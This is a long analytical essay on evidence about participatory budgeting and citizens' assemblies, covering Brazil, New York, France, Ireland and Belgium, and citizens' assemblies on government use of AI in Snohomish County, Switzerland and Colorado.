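Peru offers another way around the self-selection problem, because a 2003 law made participatory budgeting compulsory for every local government. McNulty and Abbott (2026), in *The Quiet Power of Participatory Democracy*, summarise 20 years of research there. Municipalities that put more money into the process also spent more in ways that benefit the poor, and sustained use was associated with higher incomes and better health and education. This is notable in a country with weak parties, frequent corruption scandals and eight presidents since 2017.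 But municipalities still chose how much money to commit, and those with better-organised residents committed more, so self-selection still affects the comparison.

A much larger experiment in a Chinese city provides little evidence about budgets. In *A large-scale field experiment on participatory decision-making in China*, Wu, Mai and colleagues (2024) paired similar communities and randomly introduced participatory budgeting in one of each pair. Six months later, they surveyed 7,851 residents. Those in communities with participatory budgeting reported taking part in an average of 2.0 out of nine civic activities, such as volunteering or voting in neighbourhood elections, compared with 1.6 in the other communities. This increase may be a good reason to run the process, but the study's main outcomes were behaviour and attitudes, not what the communities spent, so it doesn't show whether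 residents' choices changed spending.

*Participatory budgeting and well-being* (Touchton, McNulty and Wampler, 2024) reviewed the worldwide evidence and found very few large, rigorous comparisons of how participatory budgeting affects well-being. General claims about what it achieves therefore rely heavily on evidence from Brazil.

### How much money is at stake

A vote over a small share of a budget can't redirect much of it. If residents control 2% of spending, their votes can directly change any category's share of the budget by at most two percentage points, however much their priorities differ from the council's.

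According to Touchton and Wampler, residents in Brazil decided how to use 10% to 100% of new capital spending and, in some cities, as much as 15% of the whole budget. The estimated shifts of 1.2 to 3.3 points fit within those amounts. The Czech municipalities that set aside about 0.6% could not produce shifts that large directly. Boston's latest round distributed $2.2 million, or about three dollars per resident. Policy Options urges Canadian cities to commit at least 1% of their capital budgets, which suggests that many commit less.

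Putting even a small sum to a vote can have an indirect effect if the result influences how politicians spend the rest. This can be studied in New York, where each council member has about $5 million a year for capital projects in the district. Members who take part put 20% to 50% of it to a vote and decide how to spend the remainder after seeing the result. Four of the city's 51 districts began in the 2013 fiscal year, and 31 were taking part within six years.

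Hagelskamp, Silliman and colleagues (2020), in *Shifting Priorities*, compared capital allocations within and between districts from 2009 to 2018. Netzwerk Bürgerhaushalt's *Thad Calabrese and Carolin Hagelskamp are debating* gives the average yearly changes when a district adopted the process:

| Category | Change per district per year |
|---|---|
| Schools | about +$300,000 |
| Public housing | about +$250,000 |
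| Streets and traffic | about +$100,000 |
| Housing preservation and development | about −$200,000 |
| Parks and recreation | almost −$350,000 |

Calabrese and two co-authors analysed nearly the same records and found no shift in spending between categories. They found instead that districts with participatory budgeting funded more projects at a lower average cost. They suggest that council members were spreading favours more widely, but acknowledge that the typical $1 million limit on the sum put to the vote would also make projects smaller.

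The two teams disagree partly because they define housing differently. Calabrese's team merged the two housing categories, so a gain of $250,000 in one and a loss of $200,000 in the other almost cancel out. Hagelskamp argues for keeping them apart because public housing serves the poorest New Yorkers, while the other category covers people on low to middle incomes. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the teams also disagree about schools and parks. Hagelskamp's team had one more year of data and generally used narrower categories, so it may have been able to detect smaller changes.

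Some council members said the ballot had inspired them to fund more projects of the same kind, while others said they had used the rest of their money to counterbalance the vote. A council member who counterbalances the vote can fund every winning project without changing the district's overall priorities, in which case the vote has had little influence on spending.

Redirecting money also doesn't guarantee better services. Rothbart, Schwegman and Shybalkina (2021), in *The impact of pork-barrel capital funding in schools*, found that New York schools that won a vote received more discretionary money, but found no evidence that the money improved their finances or performance. The sums were probably too small, and capital projects such as new equipment affect teaching only indirectly.

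### Why mayors keep their promises

Brazilian budgets allow spending but don't compel it, so a mayor could legally ignore a project that residents had chosen. Gonçalves suggests that participatory budgeting had an effect anyway because residents told officials which needs were most urgent and because it put the mayor's promises on record. Residents knew how much money there was and what it was supposed to buy, and their elected delegates supervised the works.

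Several features of the process make it harder for officials to break their promises. The city announces a sum in advance, so officials can't easily say later that there was no money. The vote produces a list of named projects, each with supporters who will notice if nothing happens. Touchton and Wampler argue that winning a specific project gives neighbours a reason to stay organised and keep up the pressure, and they estimate that adoption increased the number of civil society organisations by 8%. The projects are also easy to inspect, since anyone can see whether a street has been paved. Each year's assemblies open with an update on the works approved the year before.

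Attendance in Porto Alegre grew after the first public works, which fits this account. It rose from fewer than 1,000 people in each of the first two years to 8,000 in 1992 and more than 20,000 by the end of the decade. With more participants watching, it was riskier for the city to let projects fall behind.

No study has tested these features one at a time, so we can't say which matter most. The Russian settlements that received only training come closest to a test of meetings without the rest of the process, and the meetings changed nothing there. AI developers, or anyone else who wants the same effect in another field, would need some equivalent of the fixed sum.

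### Decline and unbuilt projects

The yearly cycle also works against a government that can't deliver. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* counts 267 Brazilian municipalities that used the process for at least one term between 1989 and 2016. The number using it peaked at 137 in 2004 and then fell steadily, even as participatory budgeting spread in the rest of the world.

The study attributes this to mayors running out of money they were free to spend. A fiscal responsibility law in 2000 restricted borrowing and deficits, and other rules reserved fixed shares of revenue for health and education. Municipal investment fell by 21.7% between 1998 and 2004. Participatory budgeting mostly covers investment, so residents had less money to allocate, though some of the money they lost control of went by law to services that many of them had been asking for.

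Workers' Party leaders and officials said they could still complete simple projects such as paving and pavements, but larger works that required the city to acquire land or find outside funding often ran past the end of the mayor's term. This evidence comes from interviews, not from a count of unfinished works, though it is consistent with the figures on which municipalities kept participatory budgeting. Among municipalities with more than 50,000 people, the share of the budget that went to investment did not predict which ones adopted the process for the first time, but it did predict which ones kept it. We would expect this if mayors and residents gave up after seeing promises go unmet. Even a re-elected mayor who had used the process in the first term had only a 29% to 41% chance of continuing it.

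Other researchers blame politics. Some argue that the Workers' Party had used participatory budgeting to build a reputation and lost interest after winning the presidency in 2002. Others argue that the party had begun to govern with broader coalitions, whose members didn't want to share control of the budget. But adoption fell among parties of every kind, which suggests a wider cause. The fiscal explanation isn't proven either, because the new rules applied to every city at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

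Porto Alegre itself followed much the same course. The Workers' Party lost the city in the 2004 election after 16 years in office. Later mayors kept the assemblies but gave them less weight, and the city suspended the process in 2017. A mayor who can't deliver the promised projects has an incentive to weaken or end the assemblies, since they draw attention to every overdue project and ending the assemblies is cheaper than building what was promised.

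Communities with less administrative capacity may complete fewer of the projects chosen through participatory budgeting, according to *How Participatory Budgeting Can Improve Governance and Well-Being*. The paper notes that much of the research comes from Brazil, the United States and Canada. Delays also occur in richer cities. McDonough (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting in Europe*, recommends that cities post progress online, especially when projects run late, so that residents can tell a delayed project from an abandoned one.

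### Meetings without the power

In *Participatory Budgeting as if Emancipation Mattered* (2014), the sociologists Gianpaolo Baiocchi and Ernesto Ganuza argued that open meetings were only half of Porto Alegre's reform. The city also changed how its administration worked, tying the assemblies to its main investment decisions and letting elected participants help set the rules for dividing the money. When consultants and international agencies promoted the idea abroad, other cities mostly adopted the meetings without the administrative reform.

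According to McDonough, participatory budgeting in Europe usually pays for one-off projects with a small share of the municipal budget, whereas participants in Porto Alegre influenced spending on major infrastructure, schools and health care. Discussion has also become rarer, as small local referendums have replaced assemblies. Warsaw distributes a substantial sum, 30 million euros a year, but does so through separate citywide, district and neighbourhood votes on individual projects.

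Shkurko and Vukević make a harsher criticism of Russia in *Participatory Governance, à la Russe*, where they argue that participatory budgeting was meant to redistribute power but became a way to preserve it.

The most important omission may be the rule favouring needier neighbourhoods, which many Brazilian cities identified using an index of living conditions. The rule applied before anyone voted, so poor districts could benefit without outvoting rich ones. New York has no such rule. Each council member's money stays in that member's district, so residents can vote to move it from parks to schools but not to a poorer district.

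## How often governments act on mini-publics

It is harder to trace what became of a mini-public's advice than to check whether a city built a playground, because the government may already be doing what the members ask, may do only part of it, or may do it years later for other reasons.

### Agreement and uptake

The simplest way to measure a mini-public's influence is to count how many of its recommendations later appear in policy. This count measures agreement rather than uptake, because it can include recommendations the government would have adopted anyway. If a government adopts 20 of an assembly's 40 recommendations but would have adopted 17 of those 20 without the assembly, agreement is 50% and uptake is 7.5% (three of 40).

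Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed 131 publications on how mini-publics affect policy and found that 105 discussed agreement between policy and what participants wanted. They use a deliberative poll on Canadian energy policy to show how such agreement can mislead. Later policy matched what the participants wanted, but a close study of the decision found that it resulted from bargaining between politicians and interest groups, and that the poll had very little influence.

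Counting how often policy matches recommendations can also miss real influence. A recommendation may speed up a law that was coming anyway, or change how officials discuss a subject without appearing in any document. In Alberta, a citizens' panel on energy and climate got almost no press, yet the local council and its staff considered the report carefully. An Austrian consensus conference sent its recommendations to parliament, which did not debate them. Only 16 of the 131 publications cover longer-term effects on how governments work, the least studied kind of effect. Some mini-publics produce a list of values or a vote on broad options, which is too vague to check against policy.

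### Counting what governments adopt

The most favourable figures come from the OECD. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found data on implementation for 55 mini-publics. Public authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases, all of them in 36%, and none in 11%. Authorities also tended to reply, and in two thirds of cases they discussed the recommendations with the members face to face.

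Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė say the data on impact are limited, and the 55 cases are fewer than a fifth of those the OECD had collected. An authority that carried out its citizens' proposals has more reason to keep and share records than one that did not, so the true rates are probably lower. The figures also measure only the agreement between what citizens proposed and what authorities did.

In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) avoided some of this bias by sampling 39 processes that Spanish municipalities had run between 2007 and 2011. They took up to 20 proposals from each and used documents and 162 interviews to trace what had happened to them by 2014. Most of the processes were not mini-publics. The sample included participatory budgets, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off workshops.

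The municipalities had fully carried out 35% of the 571 proposals for which there was reliable information. They had changed or partly carried out just under a third, and had rejected or never acted on a similar share. Only three of the 39 processes had no proposals fully implemented, and only four had every proposal implemented. Most municipalities therefore chose among the proposals, which Font and colleagues call cherry-picking.

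They then estimated what made full implementation more likely:

| Condition | Chance of full implementation if true | If not true |
|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and the responsible officials both fully supported the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal fitted existing policy and practice | 42% | 26% |
| The proposal came from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals were also about 20 percentage points more likely to be rejected than cheap ones, and outside funding lowered the chance of rejection by about 15 points. Processes with a facilitator, outside consultants and good information did better than those with none of these, perhaps because a council that pays for a good process already intends to use the results. The town's size, wealth and previous experience with participation made no clear difference.

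Politicians and officials fully supported 78% of the proposals. Combined with the chances in the table, this suggests that roughly nine in ten of the fully implemented proposals already had the administration's full backing. Font and colleagues conclude that many would probably have gone ahead without any participation. The link between support and implementation may be somewhat exaggerated, because people who knew in 2014 that a proposal had succeeded may have remembered more support for it than there was.

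### Testing for cause

*Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) reports the most direct attempt to measure uptake. Pfeffer and colleagues examined 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies and asked what the government would have done about each if the assembly had never met. They compared each recommendation with policy at the time the assembly began, then looked for evidence of how later decisions came about, using more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys. Some of the experts were ministry officials who had worked on the policies.

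| Assembly | Who started or commissioned it | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | Government | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | Citizens' initiative and city government | 2 (4%) |
| Austria, 2022 | Citizens' initiative and government | 1 (1%) |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament and government | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society | 0 |

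Outside France, three of roughly 340 recommendations made a difference to policy. Two thirds of all the recommendations went further than existing policy and only one was weaker, so the low number wasn't due to assemblies asking for things governments were already doing.

Governments can agree with many more recommendations than they act on. Berlin's city government reported that it had fully or partly taken up 43 of the assembly's 47 recommendations (91%), but Pfeffer found that only two had changed anything. Official replies, in Berlin and elsewhere, often presented existing or planned policies as a response to the citizens.

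These results probably understate the assemblies' influence somewhat. The evidence was unclear for 62 recommendations, and if all of them had changed decisions, the overall rate would be 23% instead of 10%. The researchers also stopped looking between one and three years after each assembly, so they would have missed any influence that took longer. Local assemblies may also do better, since WRI's *Citizens’ Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* reports more influence at local than at national level.

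A wider review supports Pfeffer's emphasis on politics. Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, reviewed 121 articles on climate and energy mini-publics and studied cases in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden using interviews and analysis of the recommendations. They stress close links to political decision-makers, firm commitment from them, good communication, and a clear purpose for the mini-public. They also found little research on whether mini-publics affect accountability, a large gap since holding governments to account is one of the main reasons people give for running them.

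### France: 149 proposals and several counts

The French convention followed the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax. President Emmanuel Macron suspended the tax and announced a convention of 150 randomly selected citizens with a budget of 5.4 million euros, according to Grist. The members worked for nine months, and lawyers helped them write proposals that could become law. Macron promised to send the results "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation.

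The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three and agreed to pass on the other 146. What happened next depends on who is counting:

- The political scientist Dimitri Courant, whose figures Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, cite, found that the government had rejected 53% of the proposals and weakened or otherwise changed 37%. That leaves about 10% adopted as written.
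- Pfeffer found that 33% had changed a decision, often in weakened form.
- The government counted as partly or fully implemented twelve measures that, according to Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, belonged in the 2021 budget bill but were missing from it. Réseau Action Climat is a coalition of environmental groups that campaigned for the proposals.
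- The members themselves gave the government marks. Natura Sciences reports a 2.7 for its handling of ecocide, which they had wanted to make a crime and which the government turned into a lesser offence.

Courant's and Pfeffer's figures are compatible. Courant counts about 47% of the proposals as having reached policy in some form, and some of those would plausibly have done so without the convention. But a reader would think the convention had failed if they saw only the 10% figure, and that it had largely succeeded if they saw only the government's list.

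The convention wanted France to build over less open land. The environment ministry had already argued for this without success. After the convention, the ministry prevailed, and the resulting law requires France to halve the rate at which it builds on such land and to end any net loss of it by 2050. One expert told the researchers that the proposal had moved the debate forward by ten years. The convention also asked for a ban on domestic flights wherever a train takes under four hours, but the government set the limit at two and a half hours, which covers only a few routes.

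Opposition seems to have largely decided what happened to proposals. One interviewee said that a proposal's fate depended on whether the resistance to it was "sufficiently violent and strong". Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that more detailed recommendations received a better response, and that several recommendations had not been part of the political debate before the convention.

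No proposal went to a referendum. Macron had backed one on adding climate protection to the constitution, but in 2021 the two houses of parliament failed to agree on the wording.

### Ireland: one assembly, one landslide and several defeats

Since 1983 the Irish constitution had given a fetus a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in nearly all circumstances. Only a referendum could change that. Many politicians accepted that the law had to change but feared a backlash from voters, and in 2016 parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly with 99 members and a judge as chair.

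The assembly went further than many politicians had expected. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the constitutional clause in full, and 64% supported access to abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee then studied the report and recommended repeal, with abortion available on request up to 12 weeks. The government published a draft law along those lines so that voters would know what repeal meant. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted for repeal.

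The assembly probably affected the content and timing of Ireland's abortion reform more than whether it ever happened. Public opinion had been moving towards reform for years, so Ireland might well have held a referendum at some point without the assembly. The government seems less likely to have proposed abortion on request, since leading politicians had been discussing much narrower exceptions. This is a judgement, because we can't observe what would have happened without the assembly.

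The same assembly also discussed climate change and, according to the Green European Journal, was more ambitious than expected. O'Grady (2020) credits it with prompting a government plan to quadruple the carbon tax by 2030.

Other Irish recommendations have done worse with voters. The earlier Constitutional Convention of 2012–14, which included 33 politicians and 66 citizens, recommended same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for presidential candidates. In votes held on the same day in 2015, 62% of voters approved same-sex marriage and 73% rejected the lower age.

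In March 2024, voters rejected two more amendments that grew out of the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality. One would have widened the constitution's definition of the family beyond marriage, and 67.7% voted no. The other would have replaced a clause about women's duties in the home with one about care, and 73.9% voted no. But the government had changed the assembly's wording. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, in the home and in the wider community, whereas the amendment committed the state only to "strive" to support care within families. Some disability campaigners opposed it as too weak. The result is therefore weak evidence of how voters would have received the assembly's own proposal.

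Many other recommendations never got as far as a vote. Germann and colleagues mention a proposal for fixed parliamentary terms that nobody acted on.

### German-speaking Belgium: a duty to reply

The French and Irish bodies existed because national politicians wanted them at the time. Belgium's German-speaking Community, a region of just under 80,000 people with its own parliament, has tried to remove that dependence on politicians' wishes. In 2019 its parliament passed a decree creating a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months. The council chooses subjects and can call up to three citizens' assemblies a year, each with 25 to 50 members drawn by lot. Early subjects included care, inclusive education and housing.

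Under the decree, assembly members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister must then say how they will carry out each one or why they won't, and discuss their answers with the members in another public session. The council follows what happens afterwards, and there is a further public session on progress.

This arrangement stops politicians from choosing only the subjects that suit them and from leaving a report unanswered, as they can with other assemblies. Citizens still have no power to decide, because parliament may reject every recommendation as long as it explains why.

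It is less clear how much policy the council has changed. It was not among Pfeffer's six cases, and replies to every recommendation can come with very little uptake, as they did in Berlin. Unegbu and Dupont (2026) draw on 75 studies in *What's in a Name?* to distinguish institutionalization, meaning the laws, budgets and procedures that establish mini-publics, from embeddedness, meaning that politicians and the public have come to treat them as a normal part of government. The Belgian decree clearly provides the laws and procedures, but it can't by itself make ministers change their plans.

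### Conditions that go with uptake

Five conditions come up repeatedly in these cases. The evidence for most of them comes from a handful of assemblies that differed in many ways at once, so it can't show how much each condition would achieve alone.

A promise to act on a mini-public's recommendations helps when it is made in advance by someone who can keep it. Macron's promise drew press coverage, and ministers then had to justify every departure from it in public. Berlin's assembly also had a strongly worded commitment, to "comply or explain", but it came from one minister, who was using the assembly to put pressure on coalition partners.

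The assemblies differed in whether they had a named recipient with the power to act. The British assembly reported to parliament, mainly to help it hold the government to account, and the government showed little interest. The German assembly had no official sponsor and hoped to influence whichever parties formed the next coalition. The Irish parliament had asked for its assembly's advice and had a committee ready to deal with it.

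A deadline for a reasoned reply is probably the easiest condition to meet and the weakest. Scottish ministers had a legal duty to respond to their climate assembly within six months, but Pfeffer found no recommendation that changed a decision. A deadline at least creates a record that outsiders can check. That record would be more useful if the government had to say, for each recommendation, what it had planned to do before the assembly met.

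Putting a mini-public's proposal to a referendum takes the final decision away from politicians who might prefer to do nothing. But voters may reject the proposal, and the government may still control the wording and the threshold for passing. In British Columbia, 57.7% of voters supported the citizens' assembly's new electoral system in 2005, but it failed because the government had required 60%.

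Governments are more likely to adopt recommendations that are cheap or that they already favour, and the Spanish data are the strongest evidence for this. But these traits predict whether a proposal is adopted much better than they predict whether the mini-public changed the decision, because a proposal that everyone in government already supports is the kind most likely to go ahead without a mini-public.

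The best prospects for uptake may therefore lie in between, with proposals that one part of the government wants and another is blocking. The French land rule was one of these. The forms of influence Pfeffer recorded also fit this explanation. Recommendations most often added something substantial to an existing plan or gave an existing plan more momentum, with 29 instances of each. Eight introduced an idea that policymakers had not been discussing, and seven helped to break a deadlock. (A single recommendation could do more than one of these.) None stopped a government from doing something it had planned or fundamentally reversed its position. So a mini-public that wants to halt a project its sponsor is committed to has little precedent, at least among climate assemblies.

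Publicity helped in France, but Pfeffer and Newig argue in *Political embedding of climate assemblies* that its value depends on the political context. Wide attention can push an inactive government to act, but it may be unnecessary or even risky when the government is willing to act and fears a public backlash.

### What the public thinks when governments say no

Governments often hope that a mini-public will make a difficult decision easier to accept, especially for people who dislike the outcome. Germann and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,309 Irish adults in the winter of 2020–21, and published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

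Each person read about a plan to pay every adult a basic income of 200 euros a week and said whether they supported it. They then read an invented account of how Ireland had decided. The account said, at random, that there had been no citizens' assembly, that an assembly had recommended what the person wanted, or that it had recommended the opposite. Either parliament or a referendum, also chosen at random, made the final decision. That decision always went against the person's view, because people who get their way tend to think any process was fair.

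Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision, both on scales from 0 to 10:

| Change in the process | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly added, and its recommendation followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly added, and its recommendation overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

When an assembly's advice prevailed, people on the losing side were more willing to accept the result, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. When its advice was overturned, people still thought the process was slightly fairer than one with no assembly, but they were no more willing to accept the result. It made no clear difference whether parliament or voters overturned the advice. A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly in every comparison. The benefits of both came mostly from people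 with little trust in politicians.

The decision went against every participant, so an assembly whose advice was followed had always disagreed with the participant, and one whose advice was overturned had always agreed. Some of the difference between the first two rows may therefore reflect how people felt on learning that ordinary citizens had studied the question and sided against them or with them. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of the government following the advice. The sample also had too few people with little education or little interest in politics, and reading about an invented decision is a milder experience than losing a real one.

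Ignoring an assembly did no measurable harm in this experiment compared with never holding one. But Pfeffer cites experimental evidence that trust in the political system falls when a government does not honour a mini-public's recommendations. The French case is consistent with that finding. France's convention changed far more policy than any other in Pfeffer's sample, but it also produced by far the most public discontent, and many people came to see it as a failure. Macron could have avoided some of this discontent by promising less, but that would probably also have reduced the pressure that got a third of the proposals into policy.

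## Public bodies that consulted citizens about AI

Few public bodies have consulted a mini-public about AI. The most detailed account is of Snohomish County, a county of more than 870,000 people north of Seattle. In May and June 2026, it held a citizens' assembly on how its own government should use AI, the first US county known to have done so.

### How Snohomish County came to ask

Two members of the county council, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, had worked together since 2021 on reducing political division. Their work drew the attention of Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, which was looking for places to run assemblies. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) reports that the council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold one on AI. Nehring thought people would come to the subject with fewer partisan positions.

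News reports probably added urgency to an existing plan for the assembly, although Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, credits them with prompting it. The reports came out in late August, after the council's vote. Two public broadcasters had used public records to show that city staff in Everett and Bellingham were using ChatGPT for letters, policy documents and replies to residents. A follow-up in January 2026 reported that at least one Bellingham employee had prompted an AI tool to favour one software vendor over another, and that the city signed a $2.7 million contract that cost $1 million more than the losing bid.

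### Who came

Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to addresses from the voter file and tax records. It hand-delivered about 250 more to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. It then drew 40 people by civic lottery from those who replied. Members received childcare and $500 each for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which is below Washington's minimum wage. Five foundations supported the project.

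Of the 40 people chosen, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote. Some accounts, including New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for an event in November 2026, say that 40 people deliberated. But more than a quarter of the panel was missing when the assembly made its decisions. If the missing members were like the people who drop out of other North American assemblies, young people and those with the least education were underrepresented in the vote.

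The 29 panel members included a retired engineer, a social worker, a software engineer who used AI every day and a school behavioural specialist who said she was "very against AI". Despite this wide range, the panel's attitudes may not have matched the county's. The organisers describe balancing the panel on traits such as age, gender, race and location, but not on views of AI.

### "Why are we here?"

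On the first weekend, members saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and Cora, a system that helps emergency operators decide what to ask a caller. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* reports that one member asked, with an expletive, "Why are we here if they're already using this?" Another, Hillary Moralez, complained that the county had made many decisions without residents' input.

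The members' surprise was reasonable, because a county that has signed contracts and trained its staff has more to lose from a recommendation to stop than one that is still choosing. The question also assumed that the county would use AI. In an early announcement, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the question was how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". Moralez had hoped to stop the county's use of AI but came to accept that this was "completely not an option". By the end she could see a use for it in translation.

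The assembly heard from academics, a law professor, the heads of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. One speaker was a city councillor who also worked for Dell, and another ran Civic Marketplace, a company involved in government procurement. No county staff spoke. Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department, but the county executive, who heads the administration, kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

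Leaving out staff was probably a mistake. They might have defended tools they had chosen, but the organisers could have put critics on the same panel. Without staff there, members were writing rules for people they couldn't question, and had no direct way to find out which rules would be expensive or which safeguards already existed. The arrangement also did little to keep out commercial interests, since companies that sell technology could still speak.

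### The argument about the environment

Jessica Rhodes, the behavioural specialist, wanted more time on the environmental effects of the data centres that run AI. She told reporters that facilitators were dismissive and kept steering members back to the set question. Youngblood replied that they had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others then wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some negotiation the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix to the final report.

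But the county controls where data centres can be built on much of its land. On 24 June 2026, less than three weeks after the assembly's last meeting, the council suspended applications to build or expand data centres in the county's unincorporated areas, which lie outside any city. Snohomish County Council's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* covers facilities with a planned electrical load of at least two megawatts and lasts six months unless the council renews it. The stated reasons include strain on land, water and electricity, and recent proposals for data centres in the region.

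There is little evidence that the assembly brought about the moratorium. The ordinance doesn't mention the assembly, and the council passed it two weeks before formally receiving the report. Mead had watched the final vote and may have known about members' concerns, but the council had plenty of other reasons to act. The moratorium does show that the facilitators had treated a subject as a distraction when the council was about to legislate on it.

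### One vote short

Members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% of the vote to pass. They passed 35 of more than 50. One recommendation, passed unanimously, was that the county should weigh matters such as accuracy and accountability and use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem. This partly reopened the question of whether to use AI at all, since the county would have to decide for each tool.

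Other successful recommendations would require the county to:

- tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system
- have an employee check any algorithm's result that harms a resident, and offer an appeal
- audit each system as often as its level of risk requires
- set up a human oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

Some of the wording does not show that members disagreed. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit of about 5%. Some members wanted staff to disclose when AI had helped write an email, while others wanted staff not to use it for email at all. The assembly settled on disclosure.

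The 80% rule had its clearest effect on a recommendation about jobs, which said the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace "an entire department or position class". It got 79%. With 29 people voting, it needed 24 votes, and 79% corresponds to 23, so it seems to have failed by one vote when 11 of the 40 people originally selected were absent. Not all opponents were AI enthusiasts. Rhodes argued that the county couldn't justify keeping every employee while also paying for a system that did their work.

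The final report still lists this proposal as having "broad support", along with several dozen others that got between 50% and 80%. This was sensible, because a council member who saw only the 35 would not have known that about four fifths of the members wanted to protect whole departments from replacement.

### What the council has done since

Before the assembly met, the council had agreed to receive its recommendations and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The Herald reported that the council was expected to explain which proposals it would carry out, which it wouldn't, and why. Members presented the report on 8 July. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of their work a few days later.

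The recommendations have won recognition, but so far there is no documented case of uptake. Sanford (2026) reported in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that Mead had said the council probably couldn't adopt everything and that amendments were likely, but that it would be a disappointment to "file them away". New America's notice for the November event, at which both Mead and Nehring were due to speak, gives the number of recommendations but mentions no law or policy that had come from them. This is not evidence of failure, because five months isn't long for a county to write legislation.

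Youngblood considers the recommendations "pretty implementable", and many probably are. Disclosure notices cost little, and other governments have adopted similar rules without an assembly. The unanimous recommendation is a better test, because applying it seriously to tools already in use could mean giving some of them up. FIDE North America, which specialises in citizens' assemblies, is evaluating the process. It also advised on the design, so it is partly assessing its own work.

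### The Swiss assembly

In French-speaking Switzerland, the AI Center at EPFL, a federal technology institute in Lausanne, ran a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva over four days in November 2025. The centre had no power over AI policy. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the recruitment in unusual detail. The national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the invitation came with a questionnaire about AI. Of the 734 people who answered it, 177 volunteered for the assembly, and the organisers drew 40 of them.

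The organisers therefore knew something about the 557 who filled in the questionnaire but didn't volunteer, and could see part of the self-selection as it happened:

| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Placed themselves on the political right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

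The draw overcorrected the educational skew among volunteers and corrected only part of the political skew. But about 90% of the people who got a letter didn't answer. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they didn't know enough about AI. Some Belgians who refused to join other mini-publics also said they didn't know enough.

The questionnaire had asked how people felt about AI, and about 37% were positive, 31% negative and 30% neutral. The organisers could have used these answers to balance the panel, but they selected its members by age, sex, education and political position. Their report doesn't compare the volunteers' feelings about AI with everyone else's, so we can't tell whether the panel started out more favourable than the people who didn't take part.

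Members chose five subjects and agreed on 20 proposals, some for society at large and some for policymakers. They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI systems, a label for work made by humans and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They were much freer than the Snohomish members to choose what to discuss. Their proposals were broader and less specific, and several call mainly for encouragement, support or raising awareness.

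The organiser also had an interest in the outcome. In one proposal, members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example recipient. A professor from EPFL's AI Center gave the opening lecture and spoke again on the second day. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have wanted the funding anyway, since 57% of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Still, a host that might gain from the recommendations should probably leave the main lectures to someone else. Members also left with a more favourable view of AI on average. There was no control group, so the change could be due to the lectures, the discussion or spending four days as guests of an AI centre.

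Two members of the national parliament spoke to the assembly, but the centre names no authority that had agreed to reply to the proposals. If none had, nobody was required to explain why a proposal was not adopted. The centre offers the proposals as a basis for further debate.

### A deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law

Colorado's AI law regulates systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. In October 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the law's provisions. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

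Using an existing law solved a problem the Swiss assembly had. Participants could consider specific duties for the companies that build these systems and those that use them, so a legislator would know which clause an answer referred to.

The Colorado sample was small for this purpose. If opinion on a clause is about evenly split, the difference between 52 participants and 67 controls has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. Using each person's answers from before the event can narrow such margins, but a moderate change of mind among Coloradans would still be hard to tell from chance. The equivalent margin for the national groups is about 9 points, but their members don't vote in Colorado.

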